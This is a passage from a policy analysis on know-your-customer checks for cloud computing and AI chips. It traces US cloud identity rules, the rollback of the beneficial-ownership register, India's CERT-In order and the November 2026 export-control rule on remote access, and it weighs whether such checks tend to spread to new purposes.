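Unlike most bank customers, cloud customers can also leave. A rich developer can buy chips and build its own data centre, or link a larger number of older chips, which costs more and runs slower. Egan and Heim therefore wanted to keep developers on American clouds, and they warned that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would push China towards its own industry or other suppliers. Each new purpose for the checks that worries lawful customers gives some of them a reason to leave.

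Egan and Heim observe that building a data centre is impractical for most AI companies, so the customers best able to leave cloud providers are the largest, which a catastrophic-risk scheme is meant to monitor. Smaller firms would remain subject to the checks. Regulators might then extend the checks to the large companies that left, much as FATF extended its rules beyond banks when launderers moved elsewhere, and Egan and Heim's design already allows for this. The freedom to leave may therefore discourage new purposes for the scheme while giving officials a reason to cover more customers.

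### A register that shrank

Some writers treat the spread of surveillance as automatic. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen trace this view to technological determinism, the idea that technologies spread and change society by a logic of their own. They contrast it with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute the spread to what people do, including the creativity of a system's users. If people's choices cause surveillance to spread, other choices can prevent or even reverse that spread, and the US Treasury recently provided an example.

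In January 2021 Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act as part of a defence bill, over President Trump's veto. From 2024, the law's rules required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Courts blocked the rules for part of the winter of 2024–25. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing them against domestic companies, and on 26 March it exempted those companies. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz calculate in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that this left only about 20,000 foreign companies covered. Those companies no longer had to name their American owners.

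The Treasury needed no new legislation for this. The act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies, with the written agreement of the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. Similar discretion let FinCEN extend its rules on home purchases, but officials could also use it to shrink a scheme almost to nothing. In 2022 the Treasury had itself called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in American defences against money laundering. In 2025 FinCEN conceded that the exemption might bring risks, and that its earlier estimates of the reports' value had been partly speculative.

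The costs were easier to estimate. FinCEN had projected that companies would spend $21.7 billion on labour for their initial reports in the first year, and that new reports and updates would cost $5.6 billion a year after that. Companies had filed about 15 million reports by the time of the exemption, which suggests that more than half had yet to file. The argument from sunk costs was therefore weak here, because much of the cost was still to come and would fall on millions of small firms. Those firms also had an effective lobby in the small-business federation NFIB, which urged Congress to repeal the law and destroy the data.

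The exemption is now permanent, though states and prosecutors are challenging it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the final rule in a press release of 11 August, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), and promised to delete the information Americans had already filed. On 27 October, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemptions. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports their claim that the Treasury has exempted more than 99.9 per cent of the companies Congress meant to cover, and gives February 2027 as the deadline for the deletion. The two county prosecutors also sued in November. The act remains law, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to it.

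A later Treasury could therefore try to restore the duty with another rule. But if the records have been deleted by then, it would have to collect them again from millions of companies, at roughly the original cost, so deleting them may protect companies for longer than the exemption does.

The case shows that a government can remove nearly everyone from an identification scheme, so growth is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence about checks run by intermediaries, because the scheme was a central register and the Treasury kept the banks' own ownership checks, even citing them as a reason it could manage without the register. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN must still revise the banks' rule but has reaffirmed the value of checking owners when an account opens. Compute KYC would be more like the banks' checks than the register, since it too works through an intermediary. Unless the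 threshold were low, it would also burden too few companies to provoke widespread opposition from small businesses.

### What FATF's history can predict

FATF's history suggests that if cloud providers hold identity files on many customers, and an agency with an urgent problem expects to find its suspects among them, the agency will probably ask for access. It will be able to say that the extra cost is small. The request may well come through an amended list or new guidance instead of a new statute. The scheme could also widen without any change to the files themselves, as FATF's 2012 revision showed.

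FATF's history can't show how likely customer checks on computing are to spread, because people cite FATF for having grown. Estimating how often identification schemes grow would take a count that included the ones that stayed small, shrank or lost in court. FATF's pace is also a poor guide, because governments face no comparable pressure from one another over computing.

The order in which FATF added crimes is also not a guide to which purposes would be added next for compute. For each possible purpose, the test is whether the people it concerns use enough computing power to appear in the scheme's records. A company that trains a large model on pirated books probably would. A gang that sends fraudulent emails probably would not, unless the scheme also covered small accounts.

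## Cyber offence, the first purpose of US cloud customer checks

In the United States, President Trump ordered checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021 because of hacking, and President Biden added AI to the plan almost three years later. If a government instead began with checks to prevent AI catastrophes, catching hackers would be an obvious purpose to add later.

### An order against foreign hackers

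President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The reason Trump (2021) gave was that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, then destroy the evidence and move to other servers before investigators can get the records. Some rent from foreign resellers, companies that buy capacity from an American provider and rent it out, which makes the hackers even harder to trace. The order does not mention AI. Its legal basis was a national emergency over cyber attacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

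Trump gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have to record each customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each log-in. The secretary would also be able to restrict or ban accounts held by foreign people, or in foreign countries, with a record of hacking from American servers.

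Trump's order did not confine the customer records to hacking cases. It told Commerce to limit third parties' access to them, but a closing clause left authorised intelligence, military and police work unrestricted. Two days later, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users.

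Biden quickly reversed many of Trump's last orders. But he kept this one after several large-scale attacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). The article also reports that some observers linked resellers to an attack on Microsoft's Office 365 software.

The 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September, the U.S. Department of Commerce sought public advice in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It asked whether checking foreigners would in practice mean checking everyone, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. It also asked whether providers should report suspicious accounts, as banks do.

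The department received 21 comments before any rule had been drafted. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) singled out the identity checks as particularly problematic. Other commenters proposed uses for the rule that went beyond the order. Many urged Commerce to help the police get data from the companies that register internet domain names, which had become harder since the European Union's privacy law took effect.

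### How AI joined the plan

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 covered AI policy in general, and its section on cloud providers built on the 2021 order. That section told Commerce to make American providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that might help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

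That wording probably has a legal explanation. The president's powers over cloud companies came from an emergency about cyber attacks, so the legally safest way to cover AI training was to describe the models as possible hacking tools. This is some evidence that a stated purpose can constrain a scheme. The constraint was loose, though, since Commerce defined the models to include those that could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access), choosing targets, or producing disinformation.

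The 2023 order broadened the plan's purpose and the information that providers would collect. Under the 2021 order, providers would keep identity files for investigators to request case by case, whereas under the 2023 order they would also send reports on AI training directly to the Commerce Department. No provider had yet checked a customer under either order when these changes were made.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

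Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which its Bureau of Industry and Security published on 29 January. The bureau also runs export controls. Suppose a small design firm in Lisbon wanted to rent a server from an American provider under this proposal.

The firm would have needed a check however small the server was, because the identity rules had no compute threshold. The rules also covered free trials and some services that supply little computing power, such as proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another machine, and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers.

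Before opening the account, the provider would collect the firm's name, address and place of incorporation, its payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places from which it would use the server. Afterwards it would log the internet address and time of each visit to the account. It would also identify the firm's beneficial owners, using the same 25 per cent test that Egan and Heim had borrowed from the Treasury. The bureau's draft dropped the national identification numbers listed in Trump's order, because commenters had persuaded the bureau that checking them was burdensome and unnecessary.

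The provider would then verify the answers with documents or other methods of its choice, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the firm and its owners were. If it couldn't form that belief, it would have to refuse, restrict or close the account. It would keep the records for two years after the firm closed the account or last used it. An American customer would not go through verification, but the provider would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that the customer was American.

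If the Lisbon firm rented from a Spanish reseller instead, the reseller would make the same checks, and the American provider would be responsible for them. If the provider learned that the reseller was not making the checks or was tolerating hackers, it would have to act and, if the reseller did not fix the problem, end the contract within 30 days.

Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that its programme met the rules. The certificate would describe the provider's methods for checking customers and detecting attacks, list its foreign resellers, and give the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The certificate would not name ordinary customers. Commerce could inspect the programme or ask for an audit.

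The provider would report the firm to Commerce only if the firm set out to train a large model that met technical conditions the department would publish later. The provider would then have 15 days to report who the firm and its owners were, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the firm protected its trained model from theft. Commerce could ask follow-up questions about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, not just hacking.

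The secretary could also block or restrict accounts, either for a named foreign person or for a whole country in which many people used American servers for attacks. Before doing so, the secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. Each measure would lapse after a year unless the secretary published a finding that it was still necessary. A provider that broke the rules risked a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and anyone who broke them wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

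Providers could avoid the identity checks only by obtaining an exemption, which required an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The exemption did not cover the AI reports. In deciding whether to grant it, the secretary would consider whether a provider cooperated voluntarily with police investigations of hacking and joined a consortium that analysed shared data. A provider could therefore avoid collecting some identity documents by watching its customers' behaviour more closely.

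The draft's first stated purpose was to have providers keep records and verify identities "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". That wording doesn't limit the requests to hacking cases, so a detective investigating an ordinary fraud could probably have obtained the Lisbon firm's file with a valid legal demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security named fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism among the risks it had in mind when it announced the proposal.

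### The industry's objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, argued that the checks depended on hackers telling the truth about themselves. The most capable attackers, those working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, tend to break into accounts with stolen passwords and so appear to be legitimate American users. To show how fast attackers move, he cited the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered to others.

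Voci also rejected the comparison with banks. Banks check customers under international standards, whereas cloud companies abroad generally don't verify identity, so American providers would lose customers to them. He expected European governments to see the files as another means of American surveillance and to favour their own providers.

He objected separately to the AI reports because a provider can't normally see how a customer trains a model or protects it, and because the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about customers without legal process. He proposed limiting the reports to foreign customers, preferably only those from countries of concern, who used at least 10²⁶ operations on export-controlled chips within about three months. He also wanted Commerce to write separate rules for hacking and for AI, which would have made it harder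 for one purpose to gain support from the other.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain companies, focused on how many people the rule would affect. It argued that a provider must check every customer, Americans included, to be confident that a customer isn't foreign. It also feared that the vague definition of a cloud service could extend to blogging platforms, email and online storage, so that Americans would in effect need "a license to use the Internet".

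The coalition also disputed the government's cost estimate. The bureau had allowed 20 minutes for each check and put the total cost at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and at least a month on a single review. That comparison probably exaggerates the burden, since a bank's review of a corporate client goes much deeper than the proposed check on a person renting one server. But the bureau's estimate was also very uncertain, with an upper figure more than 600 times the lower one.

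The most damaging objection came from the president's own advisory committee on telecommunications security. In September 2023 it concluded, in a passage the coalition quotes, that identity checks of the kind Trump ordered "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. It added that the checks might cause friction with allies.

The bureau answered some of these objections. It believed that many providers already collected most of the data, and it let each one design checks to suit its business. It refused to exempt small companies because a hacker needs only one unguarded provider. Its main argument was that investigators need records to trace hackers, and that keeping those records for two years gives investigators time to find them. This holds even if the checks deter nobody, because a customer who gives a false name may still leave a genuine payment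 or log-in address. But the bureau admitted that it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in money, so it could not show that they exceeded the costs.

### Six years without a final rule

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order on AI, which had called for the proposal's reports on AI training. He seems to have left in place his own 2021 order, which called for its checks on hackers, but as of late 2026 no final rule carries out those checks. The cloud rule that did take effect, in November 2026, was issued under export controls.

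These delays count against the idea that customer checks spread easily. Two presidents from opposing parties supported the plan, it had a security emergency behind it, and it needed no vote in Congress, yet after nearly six years it hadn't produced a binding rule. Organised opposition from companies that would have to pay may explain part of this, as it does for the federal register of company owners.

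The delays are weaker evidence about a scheme that is already running. The argument from sunk costs applies once a government has paid for a database and companies have bought the software, and neither had happened here. The plan also gained a new purpose in 2023, although no rule was in force. Adding a purpose to a text seems to be easier than making thousands of companies act on it.

A government can quickly go further when an agency already has the power, as India did. On 28 April 2022 its Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, used an existing information technology law to order cloud companies, data centres and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's internet address) to keep customer records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The records include verified names, addresses and telephone numbers, the internet addresses assigned to each customer,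 the purpose of the service and the customer's ownership. The order covered both Indian and foreign customers. The duty to verify customers took effect in September 2022, after an extension.

Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India rather than keep such records. This shows that providers, as well as customers, can leave a scheme, though the departures did not lead CERT-In to withdraw the order. CERT-In gave cybersecurity as its reason for the order. Outsiders can do little to find out whether officials have used the records for anything else, because the government exempted the agency from India's freedom of information law in November 2023.

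### Is cyber offence a catastrophic risk?

Some cyber offence is a catastrophic risk. An attack that shut down a region's electricity and hospitals for weeks could kill a great many people, and an AI model that let unskilled users mount such attacks would belong in the same category as one that helped them design a biological weapon. The 2024 proposal takes a similar definition from Biden's order. The definition covers models that pose a serious risk to security, and its three examples are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automated attacks "against a wide range of potential targets", and evasion of human control.

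But the same proposal defines "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as any unauthorised attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. That definition covers a student guessing a classmate's email password and a gang stealing credit card numbers. Both are crimes, but neither would be a reason to set up a scheme against mass-casualty harm.

The choice of definition largely determines which customers are checked. Checks aimed at models that could carry out very large attacks can use a high compute threshold, and so cover only a few developers, at least while such models take a great deal of compute to train. No threshold would work for checks aimed at hackers in general, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. A law against catastrophic risk could therefore mention cyber attacks without extending checks to more customers, if it used the narrow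 definition and kept the threshold. If it later adopted the broad definition, officials would soon have to ask for files on small accounts.

One counter-argument is that AI is making the distinction out of date. If a capable model can find and exploit flaws by itself, a criminal with a modest budget could do damage that once took a government's hacking unit, and small accounts would then matter to catastrophic risk too. This argument gets stronger as models improve, but it depends on the assumption that checking the person who rents the machine would catch that criminal.

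### What a check on the renter would catch

The table lists the main ways an attacker can get computing power for an attack, and what a cloud provider's customer file would contain in each case.

| How the attacker gets computing power | What the provider's file contains | Use to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a large hacking model on rented chips | The organisation training it, and its owners | High, and possibly before any attack |
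| Rents servers under a real name | The attacker | High |
| Rents servers with forged documents | A false name, perhaps with real payment or log-in data | Some |
| Takes over another customer's account | The victim, and the intruder's log-in addresses | Little |
| Uses an AI model through an online subscription | The company that offers the model | Little, unless that company knows its users |
| Runs a downloaded model on privately owned machines | Nothing | None |

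The check works best in the first case, the one Egan and Heim designed theirs for. An organisation can't easily hide a cluster of tens of thousands of chips behind a stolen password, because the owner of the account would notice the bill. In the other cases, the check is most useful against careless or unskilled attackers. It still has some value there, since these attackers may well be the majority and forging papers for each new server takes time and money. But the state-backed groups that Voci described are the most able to cause a disaster, and also the most likely to use someone else's account.

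When attackers use a model by subscription, the company that runs the model is better placed to check customers. It could answer requests for help with hacking only from security professionals whose identity and employer it has verified. This check would restrict the dangerous ability directly, however much compute the user needs, without affecting people who rent servers for other reasons. Defenders would keep a tool they need to find flaws in their own systems.

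But it has some of the same weaknesses. An attacker can steal a verified professional's account, and nobody can check who uses a model that anyone can download. To notice misuse, the company would also have to monitor what verified users ask, whereas counting chip hours doesn't require monitoring individuals. The company would then hold a record of users' names, employers and questions about breaking into computers, which police investigating a hack would have good reason to request.

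## Customer checks in US chip export controls

The US customer checks on computing that became binding came through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 cloud proposal never became law, but the bureau could move faster on export controls because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment. Even so, the bureau took almost two years and changed direction several times before arriving at a rule about who rents computing power.

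### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control advanced AI chips worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), every export of these chips would need a licence, as would exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training). Eighteen allies and partners would be exempt. Officials would normally approve sales to many other countries up to a cap for each, and normally refuse sales to the most sensitive ones.

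Small orders were exempt, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer. TPP, or total processing performance, is the American measure of a chip's power, calculated by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. A company that wanted to build data centres around the world could apply for a standing authorisation, which required it to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

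On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, the administration could have restored full enforcement with another press release. According to the Federal Register's July 2026 rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the regulations required a licence to send the strongest chips to any destination, but the bureau applied this only to certain groups of countries, and to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

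### Customer checks as a condition of sale to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China and asked for customer checks in return. Until then it had refused applications by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge an application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than Nvidia's H200 or its equivalents.

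To qualify, the exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe those procedures, and the buyer's data centre must limit the computing power it rents out for both training and inference. The exporter must also list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Because the buyer is in China or Macau, the list could include most of its customers, and the US government receives it before any chips are shipped.

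Several of the other conditions concern American industry. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from customers in the United States, and total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American users have received. The bureau listed "technological superiority" among the change's objectives. So these customer checks were part of a bargain over trade and military advantage from the start.

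The Commerce Department also drafted a rule on chip exports but withdrew it in March 2026. That left unresolved to what extent Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they could not buy.

### The November 2026 rule

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Companies there built data centres to rent computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China itself.

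A ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. This is the security case for the November rule, and it is hard to fault if one accepts the ban. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, presents it as closing a way around existing restrictions. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that shutting out Chinese customers altogether would push China towards its own chips. The bureau has partly met that concern by exempting small volumes and considering licence applications case by case.

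The press release also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November. The public can still comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

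Its central provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries in the bureau's Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. The threshold counts only the power that restricted companies can use, so even a large data centre stays below it if it has no such customers.

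An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading those customers over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if the only link is digital. A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by having someone else rent for it. Holland & Knight quotes the bureau's explanation that the rule covers access by an unrestricted customer who trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides that company with models.

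The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre starts to supply restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose an operator in Finland has 300 customers and orders a thousand chips from an American server maker. Under a note to section 744.24, the server maker should obtain information about the operator's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to the bureau. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the 300 customers.

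If the operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Export law already treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking, and an operator that keeps no customer records may be unable to find a seller. The US government can thus make a Finnish operator check its customers without any Finnish law requiring it, because the operator needs the chips.

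Even if only three of the 300 customers have a Chinese parent, the operator has to check who owns all 300 to find them. A company's name and address seldom reveal its ultimate parent, and the bureau says it wrote the ownership test to catch restructurings and spin-offs. Commerce raised the same problem in 2021, when it asked whether checking foreign cloud customers would mean checking every customer.

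Small customers also count toward the threshold because it applies to restricted companies' combined use. Forty Chinese-owned start-ups renting 20 H100s each would together exceed it. An operator therefore has to classify every account to know its total.

The ownership question is also broader than the licence trigger, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The question covers any ownership or control by people in a listed country. Holland & Knight thinks the bureau may be extending the idea of a parent to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the trigger itself as covering companies that such people own or control. On the narrower reading, a Finnish start-up with a minority investor in Shanghai might need no licence, but the operator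 would still need to record the investor.

The seller and the bureau may also use that file. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller has to keep records of the operator's checks and warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. The standard in the note is enough information to verify compliance, which need not include the whole customer list. But a seller facing penalties has good reason to ask for more, and the bureau can then ask for whatever the seller holds.

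The law firm WilmerHale objects that the threshold is "notably low", less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year without a licence. The comparison is rough, because the older figure counted all the chips shipped to one buyer and the new one counts only the computing power available to restricted companies. The firm's stronger objections are that an operator may have to answer for what its customers' clients do with a model, and that the rule doesn't specifically define the "significant" volume of computing that requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale also points out that American companies get no exemption for the data centres they run abroad.

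Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' computing separate from other customers'. It would be cheaper to turn away any customer with a Chinese connection, much as some banks drop whole classes of customers to avoid penalties.

### Weapons, theft and disinformation

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists what advanced models might help a hostile state do. These uses include developing weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, "coordinated cyber-espionage", "targeted cyber-disruption", "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

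A US agency explains a rule in a preamble, and the numbered sections that follow are the law. Courts may consult the preamble when a section is ambiguous or to find out why the agency acted, but it doesn't normally create duties. The preamble's list of harms therefore doesn't make disinformation an offence or limit the bureau to those harms. Still, an official who later wanted to use customer records against a foreign influence campaign could say that the bureau had named that purpose from the beginning.

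Weapons of mass destruction clearly fit a catastrophic-risk purpose, and cyber-disruption might too if it shut down hospitals or electricity over a wide area. Algorithmic theft, which presumably means copying AI companies' models or methods, is usually a commercial loss. All of these are things a rival state's military or intelligence service might pursue.

Keeping computing power from such a state could prevent a catastrophe, for instance if its army planned to use a model to design a pathogen. But the test in section 744.24 depends on who owns the customer and how much computing power restricted companies can use, not on what a model can do. The table shows how the test applies to the same dangerous model when different developers have it.

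| Who trains the model, and where | What section 744.24 requires |
|---|---|
| An American company, in Virginia | Nothing |
| A Chinese company, in Virginia | Nothing |
| A French company, in Finland | An ownership check |
| A French company, in Finland, for a Chinese client | An ownership check, and a licence above the threshold |
| A Chinese company, in Finland | An ownership check, and a licence above the threshold |

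The first two rows follow from the legal form of the rule, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review's article on the "new toaster" points out that a chip installed in the United States has not been exported. This gap is less dangerous than it looks, because American investigators can reach data centres in the United States directly. But a scheme against catastrophic risk would still have to check all five developers, because a pathogen designed in the United States is as dangerous as one designed abroad.

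The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. This can mislead readers, since superintelligence in writing about AI risk usually means a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. The rule's term also covers ordinary software, such as an "SI tool" that suggests a second pair of shoes to an online shopper.

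The rule began with national security and foreign policy aims, so its non-catastrophic purposes are not an example of spread. They do suggest that checks against catastrophic risk may come after checks for other purposes, the reverse of the order people usually worry about. If Congress ever required checks against catastrophic risk, officials might add them to an existing export-control scheme that already had several other aims.

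### The exemption for recommender systems

A restricted company needs no licence for computing power that it uses only for a commercial recommender system. To qualify, a tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending the goods, services or content that a business offers its users. Online retailers and social media companies use such tools to choose what each person sees. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The bureau exempts recommender systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

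The exemption narrows the rule's effect on ordinary commerce, but the seller must report the arrangement to the bureau, and someone has to establish what the customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is. Egan and Heim admitted that a provider with only billing data could hardly verify a customer's stated purpose. The word "exclusively" makes this harder, since a retailer could use the chips to rank shoes all day and train a language model at night. An operator would have to trust the customer or look more closely at its work.

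The exemption also fits badly with the preamble's concern about disinformation. A social media company's recommender determines which posts spread, and a hostile government could use one to promote false stories without generating any text. The bureau may have judged that risk to be small, or the cost to business too high. Either way, it mentioned disinformation in the preamble but did not restrict one obvious means of spreading it.

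### More countries, and the Emirates

Another part of the rule applies according to where chips go, regardless of who rents them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to the bureau each month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, and the type, quantity and power of the chips. Suppliers must submit these reports without being asked, whereas section 744.24 lets companies keep much of the information until officials request it.

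The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. FATF puts similar pressure on countries with weak banking rules by listing them publicly, but its members have to agree on the list, whereas the US government decides alone.

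Law firms differ on whether the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight lists it among the destinations with a new licence requirement, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the bureau's summary of the rule list only the other five. But chips for the UAE already needed a licence before November. The July rule moved the country into a more favoured group and kept the licence requirement, except where the final recipient and every end user had approval.

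Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved entities: UAE government agencies; eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI; and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies or successfully apply to keep it.

For the strongest chips, the July rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule abolished that requirement, so the bureau would have had to write a separate one to keep the UAE covered. This probably explains what Holland & Knight describes. The UAE is therefore covered, but the duty is older than the November rule, and the UAE is not one of the five countries.

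Section 744.24 covers every foreign country, so it applies to Emirati data centres. Under the July rule, approval does not override controls of this type. G42 could therefore receive chips without a licence but still need one before renting a large number of them to a Chinese company.

### Whether the bureau had the power

The 2018 act lets the bureau control the movement of goods, software and technology. A company in Shanghai that rents a chip in Malaysia gets the results of its calculations, but the chip does not move. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

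The bureau's position is stronger for new sales, because the seller is plainly exporting something and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product. It is weaker for chips already installed abroad, where the bureau treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though nobody has moved or sold the chip. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that would require existing data centres to get a licence. If a court struck down the duties on installed chips, the seller's duty to ask about customers could survive, since it applies at the time of export.

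A rule from October 2023 requires a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China or another listed country. In the November preamble, the bureau claims that this has always included chips in a third country if such a company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

The rule's wording allows that reading. An operator that builds a data centre mainly for one Chinese tenant has, in an ordinary sense, bought the chips for that tenant. But the bureau had advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and many presumably relied on that advice. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past projects "contestable", and the National Law Review article mocks the idea that a ban had been in force since 2023 without anyone noticing. The bureau broadened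 the older rule without changing its text, much as FinCEN found authority for its nationwide property rule in the Bank Secrecy Act.

A Texas court threw out FinCEN's rule, but challenging the bureau would be harder. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the law people ordinarily use to sue federal agencies, which leaves challengers with narrower grounds, such as a claim that the bureau acted wholly outside its powers.

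### What Congress could add

The bureau had earlier asked Congress for this power by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. WilmerHale reports that the bill has had some bipartisan support but has not become law, and treats the bureau's support as a sign that officials thought they needed a new statute. The bureau could reply that it only wanted to remove doubt about its existing authority. If the bill doesn't pass before the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

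The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for confirming where they are. This could expose smuggling without anyone collecting customers' names. It would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would still be at the location listed in its paperwork. Location checks could replace some of the questions that sellers ask about diversion, but not the ownership checks in section 744.24.

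The annual defence bill, which usually passes in December, could include either measure, as an earlier one included the Corporate Transparency Act. A law that clearly gave the bureau power over remote access would settle much of the legal dispute. The bureau would also no longer have to tie each new duty to the movement of a chip, a requirement that is now one of the few legal limits on how far its customer checks can extend.

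## Copyright enforcement

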